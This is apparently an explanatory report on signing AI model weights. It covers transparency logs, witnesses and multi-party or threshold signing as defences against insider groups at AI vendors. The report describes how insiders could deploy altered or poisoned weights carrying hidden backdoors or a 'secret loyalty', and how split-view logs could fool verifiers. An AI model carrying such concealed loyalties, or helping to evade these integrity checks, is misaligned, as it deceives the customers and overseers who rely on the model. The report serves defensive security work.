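# Transparency logs and threshold signing against insiders who hold AI model signing keys

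## How AI models are signed and how insiders could misuse the key

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to an AI model's files. Anyone who receives the files can then check that they come from the developer named in the signature and that nobody has changed them since signing. The practice comes from ordinary software, where phones and operating systems have long refused or flagged programs without a valid signature.

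A model's most important files hold its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Customers can learn almost nothing by reading them. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, said on the foundation's podcast in July 2026 that users discover a malicious model only when they run it. Customers therefore rely heavily on knowing where the weights came from.

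A vendor signs its models with a secret key that its own staff control. An insider group, meaning a few people at the vendor who act together and have legitimate access to signing, releases or training, could put the vendor's signature on altered weights. These are weights changed without the vendor's proper approval and presented as the official model. Security engineers have proposed two remedies. One is a transparency log, a public list of everything the vendor signs, from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The other is threshold signing, which requires several people or devices to take part in each signature. It is an open question whether either would stop an insider group or only expose it afterwards.

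### Digests, signatures and the device that holds the key

Suppose a vendor delivers a large language model to a government agency, which will run it on its own computers. The weights take up one terabyte, and the largest models now reach or exceed that size, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). The vendor has split the weights into fifty files of 20 gigabytes each. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends chunks of about this size. The delivery also includes two small files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model takes as input.

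A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the digest is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight gives a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The agency can therefore compare two 20-gigabyte files by comparing two strings of 64 characters.

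A digest doesn't identify who computed it, so the vendor adds a signature. The vendor holds a signing key, a very large secret number, and publishes a matching public key. A program combines the signing key with a digest to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that digest. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check.

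Where the key sits makes a difference. In the simplest arrangement it is a file on a disk, and anyone who can read the file can copy it and sign things elsewhere for as long as customers trust the key. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds the key and signs on request without releasing it. The standard open-source tool for signing models can use such devices through PKCS #11, the usual software interface to them, as the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains. (Sigstore is an open-source project that builds signing tools.)

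A hardware security module (HSM) makes the key hard to steal, but it doesn't vet what it signs. It receives a list of digests, or a digest of that list, rather than the weights themselves, and the digest of an altered file looks like any other digest. So a person with legitimate access can get a signature on whatever they submit.

### One signature over a list of files

If the vendor signed each of the 52 files separately, somebody could combine last year's tokenizer with this year's weights and every signature would still pass. If it signed the whole terabyte as one object, it would have to process everything again after a correction to the configuration file, and the agency could not check one part without the rest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) describes the OMS format, which avoids both problems by putting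 one signature on a list of the files.

The signing program computes the digest H(f) of each file f and writes a manifest M, which pairs each file's path p with its digest:

M = (p₁, H(f₁)), (p₂, H(f₂)), …, (p₅₂, H(f₅₂))

It then signs M with the signing key and stores the result in a small separate file, usually named model.sig, that is distributed with the model. Red Hat describes this file as three nested layers. The innermost layer is the manifest. An envelope around it joins the manifest to its signature, and a bundle around the envelope holds whatever the recipient needs to check the signature, such as the public key or a certificate that ties the key to a company. The format lets vendors use a bare key, a corporate certificate or Sigstore's own service, which issues a short-lived certificate for each signing and records the event in a public log.

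The agency checks the model in the order set out in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. The agency first decides, under its own policy, whether it trusts the identity behind the signature. Its verification software (the verifier) then checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digest of every file on disk and compares each digest with the manifest. The model passes only if all of them match. CoSAI recommends doing this straight after the download and, ideally, again just before the model loads into memory, because someone could change the files in between.

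Signing works well for detecting changes made to a model after it was signed. In a demonstration, Red Hat's engineers signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model and verified it successfully. They then deleted its configuration file and ran the check again, and the verifier reported a mismatch. CoSAI says that signatures completely eliminate the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model between the producer and the customer, which is fair as long as the customer runs the check.

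### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, just before publishing them, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM followed with its Granite 4.0 models, each of which ships with a model.sig file, according to Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still labels the practice experimental, and IBM has changed its method. Customers check models up to version 4.2 against an IBM identity registered with Sigstore, and models from version 5.0 onwards against a conventional certificate. NVIDIA's customers also verify against a certificate. The signing tool's documentation describes an entry in the public log only for the Sigstore method, so IBM's newer signatures may not appear there.

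Maruseac said on the podcast that Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets, has worked with OpenSSF on signing models as users upload them and verifying the signatures on Kaggle's servers.

Model producers have adopted signing faster than their customers have adopted checking the signatures. NVIDIA's packaged software for running models automatically compares checksums of the downloaded files, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate step that the customer has to carry out. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found more widely that producers sign models but that enforcement at the point where servers download them "remains manual". An add-on for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software on clusters of servers, can verify a model before it starts, but an operator has to install it and mark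 the workloads it covers. Maruseac said that PyTorch and similar frameworks might in future refuse to load a model with a bad signature. Part of the reason for the lag is that checking large models is slow. The GPU verification paper argues that today's processor-based methods slow down in proportion to a model's size, which makes it impractical to check a terabyte at every stage.

Many users also run files that no vendor signature covers. To fit a model onto ordinary hardware, third parties quantize it (store each weight with fewer bits), which changes every digest. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the process for an outsider to repeat it and compare the result. Missing information seems to be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. For four repositories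 that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the makers had left out and reproduced seven of eight target files bit for bit on one common type of processor.

Customers of most frontier models cannot check a signature against the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models over the internet, and the weights stay on servers that the vendor or a cloud partner runs. The customer sends text and gets text back, and has no files from which to compute a digest. If anyone checks a signature, the vendor does, on systems that its own staff control. The agency in the example is in a much better position than most customers because it has the fifty weight files on its own disks.

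### Five routes past the signature

A valid signature shows that somebody used the key, but not whether they used it properly. The agency's check uses only a public key, a manifest and some files, so it can't show whether a safety evaluation or release meeting took place, or whether a manager consented. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest third party who quantizes a model can sign a tampered file just as validly as an honest one signs a faithful copy. A dishonest group at the vendor can do the same.

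Such a group might alter a model's weights to weaken its safety training, for example, or to make it write code with hidden flaws. Researchers worry most about a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition in a model to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that person or organisation the principal, and gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. The loyalty is secret if operators, auditors and users do not know of it, so a model whose published rules favour its maker would not count.

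An insider group could get altered weights into use under the vendor's name in five ways.

1. **One authorised person signs altered weights.** The vendor lets a single release engineer or automated account request signatures, and that person submits a manifest of the altered files. The agency's check succeeds.
2. **A group large enough to meet the approval rule signs them.** The vendor requires a quorum, say any two of five release managers, and two of them are in the group. Every formal requirement is met, and the check succeeds again.
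3. **Someone copies the key and uses it elsewhere.** The signature is genuine, but the vendor's own signing system has no record of it. A well-run HSM exists to block this.
4. **Someone alters the weights before an ordinary approval.** The people who approve and sign act in good faith. They sign what the release process hands them, and the change is already inside.
5. **The vendor or an intermediary serves altered weights where nothing checks the signature.** The group needs no signature at all. The vendor's own servers are the obvious place, and quantized copies and customers who skip the check offer others.

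Route 4 is easy to overlook because the signers do nothing wrong. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signed statements at both points so that a difference would show. Comparing these statements would not reveal tampering during training, because the change would already be present when the first statement is signed. Maruseac described a small real case on the podcast, in which interns sabotaged other interns' training by corrupting a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from which the training then restarted.

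The SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, is a much larger precedent from software. CoSAI cites it as an example of what happens when signing keys leak, but the public record fits route 4 better. The intruders inserted their code while the company's systems were building the product, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual, so the intruders didn't need to steal the key.

On routes 1 to 4 the agency's verifier accepts the altered model, and on route 5 no verifier checks it. Plain signing protects against outsiders who tamper with files in transit, but not against the people who run the signing process, except that an HSM makes the key harder for them to copy.

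### Swapped weights against poisoned data

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that the main ways to corrupt a frontier model are to poison its initial training data or its fine-tuning data, and they do not treat the signing key as central. Outsiders can poison the initial training data by planting text on public websites. The paper cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning the fine-tuning data mostly takes insider access, since that data is largely private, but an insider can study the vendor's filters and design poisoned data to get past them.

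They rank direct changes to the weights lower because they expect developers to notice them. Setting weights to zero leaves an obvious trace, and adding random noise raises the model's error rate sharply above the values that developers record with each checkpoint. The exception is what they call a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. They consider signing checkpoints and verifying where the weights came from at each stage of development to be the most promising defence. They add that several people should have to authorise a deployment, that someone independent should confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and that the vendor should regularly compare the models on its servers with reference digests. This last measure is directly relevant to route 5.

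This ranking is based on expert judgement, not measurement, and covers every kind of attacker. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, though the two groups overlap somewhat because intelligence services recruit employees. Data poisoning ranks first partly because outsiders can do it, which matters little to a group already inside. Such a group could also swap a model and sign the replacement, so signed checkpoints protect against this only if the signers are not the people swapping the model. Executives are a particular worry because many can override the controls.

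The ranking may still hold for insiders, though for a different reason. A model trained on poisoned fine-tuning data (route 4) passes through the vendor's normal approvals, so nobody has to misuse a key or explain an odd signature. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that outsiders can poison public data precisely enough to instil a sophisticated secret loyalty, which again points towards people with access to the later stages of training. If they are right, the most attractive method for an insider group uses only genuine signatures from honest signers.

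### Stopping altered weights or finding them later

Prevention means that the agency never accepts altered weights, either because its verifier refuses to load them or because the insider group cannot obtain a signature that the verifier would accept. Detection means that the agency accepts the weights, but the group leaves evidence that someone outside the group can find. If the agency runs the altered model for six months before an outside researcher finds a signature that the vendor cannot explain, the attack has been detected but not prevented. A record that only members of the insider group can read counts as neither prevention nor detection.

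The distinction matters more for models than for most software because a vendor can withdraw a bad release within hours of discovering it, but not the advice the model gave or the code it wrote in the meantime.

Advocates of public logs argue that a group that must publish every signature can no longer act secretly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* claims that monitoring a log will keep a rogue insider from releasing models under the company's name. Advocates of splitting the power to sign want to prevent bad signatures from being made at all, by ensuring that no one person, and preferably no small group, can produce one. Sceptics of both remedies reply that the people who approve a model cannot recognise altered weights, so honest signers would sign them and a properly run log would list them.

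## The case for public logs

When the Sigstore project released its tool for signing models in April 2025, it recommended that every machine-learning team sign through its service, which records each signature in a public log. Sigstore wrote that a company could then monitor signing "such that a rogue insider cannot release new models" under its name, which, read literally, means that monitoring would prevent such releases.

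The engineers who first designed such logs, for website certificates, claimed only that they help people detect bad certificates. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a way to publish certificates as companies issue them, so that anyone can notice a suspect one. In a later version of the specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance" but let interested parties detect it. Detection is also the stated purpose of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures on any kind of file. It is meant to expose malicious and unintended use of a signing key, which is very close to the insider problem.

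### The DigiNotar breach

A website certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular site. A browser accepts certificates from any authority on its list. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority on that list, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains. Anyone who held it and could intercept a user's connection could pose as Google without triggering a warning in most browsers. Google had no way of seeing the certificate because it hadn't requested it. The fraud was discovered weeks later, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which carried its own list of Google's genuine keys.

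Certificate Transparency grew out of this episode. If every authority has to publish each certificate it issues, Google can search the published list for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Laurie and his co-authors also intended that browsers would eventually reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would leave the authorities little choice but to publish.

Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, so it could log model signatures. In the 2011 DigiNotar failure, the company best able to recognise the bad certificate was Google, which was outside DigiNotar and had good reason to look. A model signature, however, names the vendor that the insiders work for, so the people best able to recognise a bad entry are colleagues of the people who made it. Sigstore's stronger claim holds only if some of those colleagues are outside the insider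 group, know what the company meant to sign, and read the log.

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (December 2025), the cryptography engineer Valsorda argues that a log lets an operator stake its reputation in exchange for time. Users accept an entry now, and someone able to judge it reviews it later, perhaps by hand. This account of the bargain suits models better. He adds that logs are useless without monitoring.

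### How a log proves what it contains

Transparency logs let readers check that nothing has disappeared from a vendor's list of everything it has signed. With a plain published list, readers would have to download the whole list each day and compare it with the previous day's copy. Logs avoid this by using a Merkle tree, a structure that combines digests into further digests until a single one represents the entire list.

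Take a log with eight entries, d₀ to d₇. Suppose d₅ records the vendor's signature on the model that the government agency has received. The log software first computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on upwards:

```
                  R8
            /            \
         Q03              Q47
       /     \          /     \
     P01     P23      P45     P67
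     / \     / \      / \     / \
    L0  L1  L2  L3   L4  L5  L6  L7
```

With H for the digest function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end, Laurie and colleagues define the levels as follows:

- L₅ = H(0x00 ‖ d₅), and likewise for the other entries
- P₄₅ = H(0x01 ‖ L₄ ‖ L₅), and likewise for the other pairs
- Q₄₇ = H(0x01 ‖ P₄₅ ‖ P₆₇), and likewise for Q₀₃
- R₈ = H(0x01 ‖ Q₀₃ ‖ Q₄₇)

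The leading byte marks whether the input is an entry (0x00) or a pair of digests (0x01). Without it, somebody could present two joined digests as an entry. Changing any entry changes every digest on the path above it, including the root, R₈.

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head or checkpoint, is only a few hundred bytes long but commits the operator to the exact content and order of all eight entries.

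An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree. The agency already has d₅, and the vendor supplies the digests L₄, P₆₇ and Q₀₃ along with the model. The agency's verifier then computes the hashes up the tree, starting from d₅.

1. It computes L₅ from d₅.
2. It joins L₄ and L₅ and computes P₄₅.
3. It joins P₄₅ and P₆₇ and computes Q₄₇.
4. It joins Q₀₃ and Q₄₇, computes the root, and compares the result with the root in the signed tree head.

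If the two roots match, d₅ is in the tree. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't there, someone would have to find other data with the same digest, which nobody knows how to do. The verifier doesn't need the other seven entries. It also works offline, as Valsorda points out for his own design, because the proof and the tree head arrive with the file and the log's public key is already in the software. An agency that keeps its computers off the internet can therefore still check the proof.

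The proof stays small as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. A proof in a tree of n entries needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up. For about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), that is 20 digests of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Logs in everyday use grow much larger. Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed Go's checksum database to stop anyone from slipping changed code into packages for the Go programming language. It held 50,138,204 entries in February 2026, according to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*. A proof for one of them takes at most 26 digests, or 832 bytes, while the model in the example takes up a terabyte.

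A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the agency saved a tree head when the log had six entries and its root was R₆ = H(0x01 ‖ Q₀₃ ‖ P₄₅). The log software now supplies P₄₅, P₆₇ and Q₀₃. The agency's verifier combines Q₀₃ with P₄₅ and should get the old root. It then combines P₄₅ with P₆₇ to get Q₄₇, combines Q₀₃ with that, and should get the new root. If the operator had replaced d₂ in the meantime, Q₀₃ would have changed, and no set of digests could produce both roots. According to Laurie and colleagues, such a proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 digests for a log of n entries.

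Neither proof requires trusting the operator's account of the past. If a group of insiders gets its signature into a log and later persuades the operator to delete it, the next consistency check will reveal the deletion.

### One model through Sigstore

For signing, Sigstore runs Fulcio, a certificate authority that issues certificates to people and automated systems, and Rekor, the log of signatures. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the sequence in detail, which for the agency's model is as follows.

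1. The vendor's release system generates a new pair of keys in memory. The secret key never reaches a disk or Sigstore's servers.
2. The release system logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and gets an identity token. This is a signed statement that the holder controls a particular account.
3. It sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token, records a draft certificate in a public log of its own, and returns a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
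4. The release system signs the manifest, the list of digests described earlier, with the secret key.
5. It uploads the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which adds an entry.
6. The vendor stores the certificate and the inclusion proof with the model, so that customers can check them long after the certificate has expired.

The agency's verifier retraces these steps. It confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the account the agency expects, and that Fulcio's log contains the certificate. It checks the signature and looks for evidence that the vendor signed while the certificate was valid. Finally, it checks that Rekor contains the entry.

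This arrangement almost completely prevents an insider group from stealing a signing key, because the vendor has no long-lived key to copy and use elsewhere. But whoever controls the account that can request certificates can still sign. According to Sigstore's own analysis, an attacker who compromises that account can sign anything that customers trust it to sign. A release engineer in the group would already have access to the account.

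According to the same Sigstore analysis, a valid signature shows that the signer logged in with a given identity at a given time. It does not guarantee "that the signer should have signed the given message", or that the software is any good. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement's claim that a rogue insider "cannot" release models, and the analysis is the more careful document. The design does guarantee that every signature leaves two public records, one in Fulcio's log when the certificate is issued and one in Rekor when the signature arrives. Sigstore's *Security model* adds that an unauthorised certificate is useless to an attacker who keeps it out of the log, because verifiers must not trust unlogged certificates. It also says that misbehaviour may still go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

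### The state of Rekor

Two versions of Rekor currently run side by side. Version 2 became generally available on 10 October 2025, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. It publishes the tree as tiles, which are fixed blocks of digests that any web server can deliver as ordinary files. It also starts a new log at a new address from time to time and freezes the old one.

In the original certificate system, a log operator returns a signed timestamp as soon as it receives a certificate. The timestamp is a promise to add the certificate, so a browser may accept a certificate that isn't in the log yet. To find out whether the operator kept its promise, someone has to use the timestamp later to request an inclusion proof. Rekor v2 takes a few seconds to add the entry, then returns an inclusion proof instead of a promise. The vendor can ship the proof with the model, which lets the agency check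 that the entry is already in the log.

Version 2 also makes it easier to look for misuse. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the company moved AICR, one of its software tools, to the new log so it could find any entry made under AICR's release identity that didn't come from a release. Such an entry would point to a stolen account or key. Version 1 can't be searched by that kind of identity, and NVIDIA measured a full scan running about 50 times slower than the log grew. Version 2's tiles allow a scan roughly a hundred times faster.

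Sigstore (2026) planned in its first-quarter report to make version 2 the default within months, but it now intends to keep version 1 as the default on its public service "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 requires changes to signing and verifying software, and the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will require further changes. Version 2 remains in production for anyone who opts in. So a vendor that signs a model with default settings today gets an entry in the version 1 log, which is harder to monitor.

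### Signatures made with ordinary keys

All of this applies only to logged signatures, and a vendor that signs in the OpenSSF format with an ordinary key or a corporate certificate may never log its signatures.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the model signatures in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue are in any public log. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* (October 2025) lists model signing in NGC as an adoption of Sigstore's technology and dates it to July 2025, although NVIDIA dates its own signing from March. But customers check NGC models against an NVIDIA certificate, and a vendor can use Sigstore's file format with its own certificate without ever contacting Rekor, Sigstore's public log. An NVIDIA customer who uses the certificate method therefore can't conclude from a passing check that a public record exists.

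There is no technical reason to keep signatures made with ordinary keys out of the log. NVIDIA's AICR logs its signatures to the public Rekor v2 log by default, including those made with a long-lived key in a key-management service. Cosign, Sigstore's general signing tool, also uploads signatures from both kinds of key unless the user opts out, according to Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!*. It is unclear whether key-based signatures for the models in NVIDIA's catalogue also go into a public log by default.

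The gap matters for the insider problem because a vendor with a long-lived key could log forty releases, and a group inside it could then sign a forty-first without logging it. The signature on the unlogged release would still be valid, so only a verifier that requires an inclusion proof would reject it.

### A log with two faces

The main technical objection to logs is that the operator could be dishonest too. Both proofs compare data with a signed tree head, and the operator decides which tree head each person receives.

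If the insider group has an accomplice who controls the eight-entry log from the earlier example, the accomplice can give the agency one tree and everyone else another, which is called a split view. The two trees share entries d₀ to d₆, but d₇ is the signature on altered weights in the agency's tree and the signature on some harmless program in the public one. The accomplice signs a tree head for each. The agency's inclusion proof passes, and people who monitor the public tree find nothing suspicious because the bad entry isn't there.

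Laurie and colleagues concede that a log which shows different views to different clients can get around their auditing methods, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party until better defences exist. In an exchange on a security mailing list on 1 January 2026, Collin Funk raised the same worry about Sigstore, asking whether it depends on one central Rekor log. Simon Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, agreed that it does but saw no major problem, because monitors and witnesses check the operator.

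The strength of the objection depends on who runs the log. To create a split view in the public Rekor log, the group would need an accomplice at Sigstore or a stolen copy of the log's key, which is much more than access to the vendor's release system. But Sigstore's software also lets a vendor run a private log on its own servers. The same small group might then control both the signing account and the log, which would make a split view much more realistic.

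A split view is awkward to maintain because no consistency proof can connect the two trees. The accomplice has to keep serving the agency from a separate branch for as long as the agency checks for updates. If the agency receives even one tree head from the public branch, the mismatch exposes the fork.

Gossip exploits this weakness by having users and monitors exchange the tree heads they have received and check them for consistency. Two signed heads with the same number of entries and different roots prove misconduct, and the operator can't deny having signed them. The Go software saves the latest tree head on each developer's machine, and the developer can upload it to Source Spotter, which checks it against its own copy of the database and reports the result. Sigstore's threat analysis similarly assumes that several monitors compare what they have seen.

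Gossip can reveal a split view to an agency only after the agency contacts a party on the other branch, perhaps long after it has deployed the model. An agency with isolated computers might never send its tree head to anyone. Witnesses, by contrast, can reject the fork before the agency accepts the model.

### How witnesses defeat a split view

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log's tree heads after checking that the log has only grown. *Witness* (2025), the documentation for an open-source witness program, describes countersigned heads as protection for users against split views.

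1. The log operator sends each witness the new tree head with a consistency proof that starts from the last head which that witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof. If both pass, it adds its own signature and the time, and stores the new head in place of the old one.
3. If the proof fails, the witness refuses to sign.
4. The operator attaches the countersignatures to the tree head, and the vendor ships them with the inclusion proof.
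5. The agency's verifier holds a list of n witnesses and their public keys. It accepts the tree head only if at least k of them have countersigned it.

Any honest witness that has signed the public tree of eight entries will refuse to sign the agency's version, because no consistency proof can link the two. To fool both the agency and the monitors, the accomplice therefore needs k countersignatures on each tree.

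Simple counting shows when that is possible. Let f be the number of dishonest witnesses. An honest witness can sign at most one of the two trees, which gives n − f signatures. A dishonest one can sign both, which gives another 2f. The total is n + f, and the accomplice needs 2k. The split view is therefore impossible when n + f is smaller than 2k, or

f < 2k − n

With five witnesses and a requirement of three, a bare majority, the right-hand side is 1. A single dishonest witness can then break the scheme by signing both trees, while two honest witnesses sign the agency's and the other two sign the public's. The honest witnesses can follow the rules and still miss this, because each compares the log only with what it saw before. If the agency requires four of the five, the right-hand side rises to 3, so the scheme survives two dishonest witnesses.

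Stricter rules make it easier to block updates. Under a 4-of-5 requirement, the agency can't accept any new tree head, and so any new release, if two witnesses are offline. A group with two cooperating witnesses could also block updates, though it couldn't forge a view.

The formula also rests on conditions that are easy to miss.

Monitors have to require the same countersignatures that the agency does. If they accept a tree head with only the operator's signature, the accomplice can give the witnessed tree to the agency and an unwitnessed one to the monitors, even if every witness is honest.

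The countersignatures also have to be recent. Otherwise, the accomplice could keep showing monitors the genuine tree head from before the bad entry instead of forging a second tree. That head is consistent with the later one, so no proof would fail. The first version of Valsorda's key server had this gap, and he recommends closing it by checking the time on the witnesses' signatures, which took about 15 more lines of code.

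The agency also needs a trustworthy list of witnesses. If the vendor supplies a preconfigured verifier, a group at the vendor could choose the witnesses. Sigsum's designers assume that an attacker controls the signer's secret key, the system that distributes the files, the log itself and a few of the witnesses, but not the user's own trust policy, which names the log and the witnesses.

Finally, the verifier has to carry out its checks correctly, and in August 2026 Go's was found not to. *Ignore unrelated, unauthenticated hashes in Lookup* (2026), an entry in OSV, an open database of software flaws, describes how a malicious checksum database, working with the server that delivers packages, could make the Go software accept code that was not in the log. Nobody could have discovered the attack by examining the log. OSV's *GO-2026-6179*, which credits Valsorda with the discovery, records a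 companion flaw in which every release before the August fixes failed to check some tiles against the digests above them. Go's database is among the most established logs in software, so these flaws are a warning for model verifiers, which are much newer.

### Which logs have witnesses in 2026

Witnessing is better developed as a design than as a working service. Of the three logs most relevant here, Sigsum has made the most progress. Its verification tool takes a policy that names trusted witnesses, so ordinary verification includes checking their countersignatures. A recent release of Sigsum's deployment software lets witness operators fetch the list of logs they should watch from a shared directory, which should make it easier to add new logs. Sigsum could log a model signature as easily as any other, since its entries contain only a checksum, a digest of the public key and a signature.

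The OmniWitness network covered logs including Go's checksum database and Sigstore, according to Transparency.dev, a community site for people who build transparency logs. Google's TrustFabric team built the network's software. But a witness's countersignature protects users only if their software requires it, and a witness can countersign a log even when no user's software does. For Go, the better-documented safeguards are the tree head that each developer's machine saves and outside auditors such as Source Spotter.

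Rekor v2 was meant to include witnessing from the start. When it was released in October 2025, the project said witnessing would come soon, and Sigstore's *Releases* lists "Enable log witnessing" among the changes in version 2.0.1 a month later. NVIDIA also describes witnessing as part of version 2. These sources show that the software supports witnessing, but not whether independent witnesses countersign the public log today, or how many would satisfy a strict quorum. The default log is still version 1.

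Dependable witnesses are also scarce. Transparency.dev's witness page lists two run by TrustFabric, one for development and one for staging, the last trial stage before full service. The team says it is still preparing its production witness and warns that it may reset the development witness without notice. A witness that has lost its record of the last tree head it signed could countersign a fork without detecting it. An agency that wanted to require four of five independent production witnesses for a model in Rekor probably couldn't rely on finding them yet.

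### What a log entry establishes

When all the parts work, the vendor logs every signature, the agency's verifier requires an inclusion proof with enough countersignatures, and monitors see the same tree. The insider group can still sign altered weights and deliver them to the agency, but doing so leaves a log entry that neither the group nor the log's operator can remove unnoticed. The agency also keeps proof of that entry alongside the model.

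If a researcher later finds a hidden flaw in the agency's copy, anyone can compute the digests, find the entry and show which account signed the model and roughly when. The vendor can't claim that an outsider forged the file. The entry is especially revealing if the group used a copied key, because the vendor's honest staff can compare the public log with their own signing records and find a signature that those records don't include.

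The entry is less useful for identifying who was responsible, because a certificate may name an automated release system instead of a person. To find out who started the release, an investigator needs the vendor's internal records, which members of the group may be able to edit.

Above all, nothing in a log distinguishes altered weights from approved ones. A Rekor entry contains a digest, a signature and a certificate or public key. A monitor can see that the vendor's account signed something at a certain hour, but can't tell from the digest whether it was a planned release, a test or a model with a secret loyalty. Witnesses can't tell either, because they check only that new entries were added without changing old ones. Transparency.dev gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness can't judge whether an entry is legitimate firmware, so monitors who know the field must do it.

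Valsorda ran into a related difficulty when he replaced the public keys in his log with their digests. He warns that the server has to keep every original key, because a monitor can't distinguish losing a key from hiding a malicious one. For models, the originals are terabytes of weights that a vendor may never have published. If an unexplained digest appears under the vendor's name and the vendor says it has deleted the files, the log shows that the signature exists, but monitors can't use it to learn what was signed.

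## The case for splitting the power to sign

A log entry appears only after somebody has made the signature, and the agency may already be running the altered weights by the time an outsider reads the entry. Advocates of splitting the power to sign want to prevent the bad signature in the first place, and they argue that only requiring more than one signer will stop a single person from producing it. A release engineer who needs two colleagues to sign with her has to recruit or deceive them before she can sign altered weights as the vendor.

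Banerjee and Aarne want AI developers to require authorisation from several people before a model goes into production, and to record who approved it, what testing took place and how the model should behave. They would extend the rule to changes in the training data and in the filters that screen it, which would cover part of route 4, where someone alters the weights before an ordinary approval. Other guidance is less strict. For weights at the deployment stage, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists encryption, secure storage and access based on a person's role. Those controls reduce the number of people who can act, but each person with access can still act alone.

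Banerjee and Aarne describe a rule for organisations and leave open how to enforce it. A vendor could set its release software to require two approvals before requesting a signature from the HSM, but whoever administers that software could switch the setting off. Stronger versions build the rule into the signing device, the customer's verifier or the mathematics of the key.

### Three ways to require a quorum

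In an HSM quorum, one device holds the whole signing key. It produces a single ordinary signature only after enough operators have presented their credentials, for example three of five people with smartcards.

In a multi-signature, each of the five people has a separate key. Three of them sign the same manifest, and the verifier checks and counts the signatures. The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design for protecting software updates, works this way. Its root file lists the public keys for each role and the number of signatures the role requires. A new root file needs enough signatures to satisfy both the old file's rule and its own, so a group that can't meet the existing threshold can't lower it.

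In a threshold signature scheme, five people might, for example, each hold a share of one key. Any three of them can jointly compute a signature without assembling the key, and the result passes the same check as a signature from a single signer.

| | HSM quorum | Multi-signature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where a thief can get the power to sign** | One device, its backups, or the place where staff created the key | k separate keys, in k places | k shares, in k places, or anyone who ever held the whole key |
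| **Does the signature show who took part?** | No | Yes, it shows which keys signed | No |
| **What the verifier must support** | An ordinary signature check | A list of keys and a rule for counting signatures | An ordinary signature check |
| **Who can change the quorum rule** | Whoever administers the device | Whoever controls the verifier's list; in TUF, a quorum of the existing root keyholders | Any k shareholders, who can rebuild the key and share it out again |

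With either an HSM quorum or a threshold signature, the agency in the running example sees only one signature and one public key. It can't tell whether three people took part or one, so it has to trust the vendor to enforce the rule. With a multi-signature, the agency's own verifier enforces the rule by counting signatures, much as it would count witnesses' countersignatures on a log. The multi-signature is therefore the best of the three against insiders who administer the vendor's systems, provided that the agency gets its list of keys from a source those insiders don't control. An investigator can also see later from the file which three keys signed.

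Requiring separate signatures means changing the verifier, because the OpenSSF format puts one signature on the manifest. A vendor could ship three signature files with the model, one from each signer, and the agency could run the check three times, but somebody would have to write and maintain the rule that all three must pass. Threshold signatures need no change on the customer's side, which probably explains much of their appeal.

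### What a stolen key does to an approval rule

In May and June 2023, intruders read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They got in with forged access tokens, which are signed statements that identify the user to a mail server. The signatures were genuine. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board describes it as affiliated with China.

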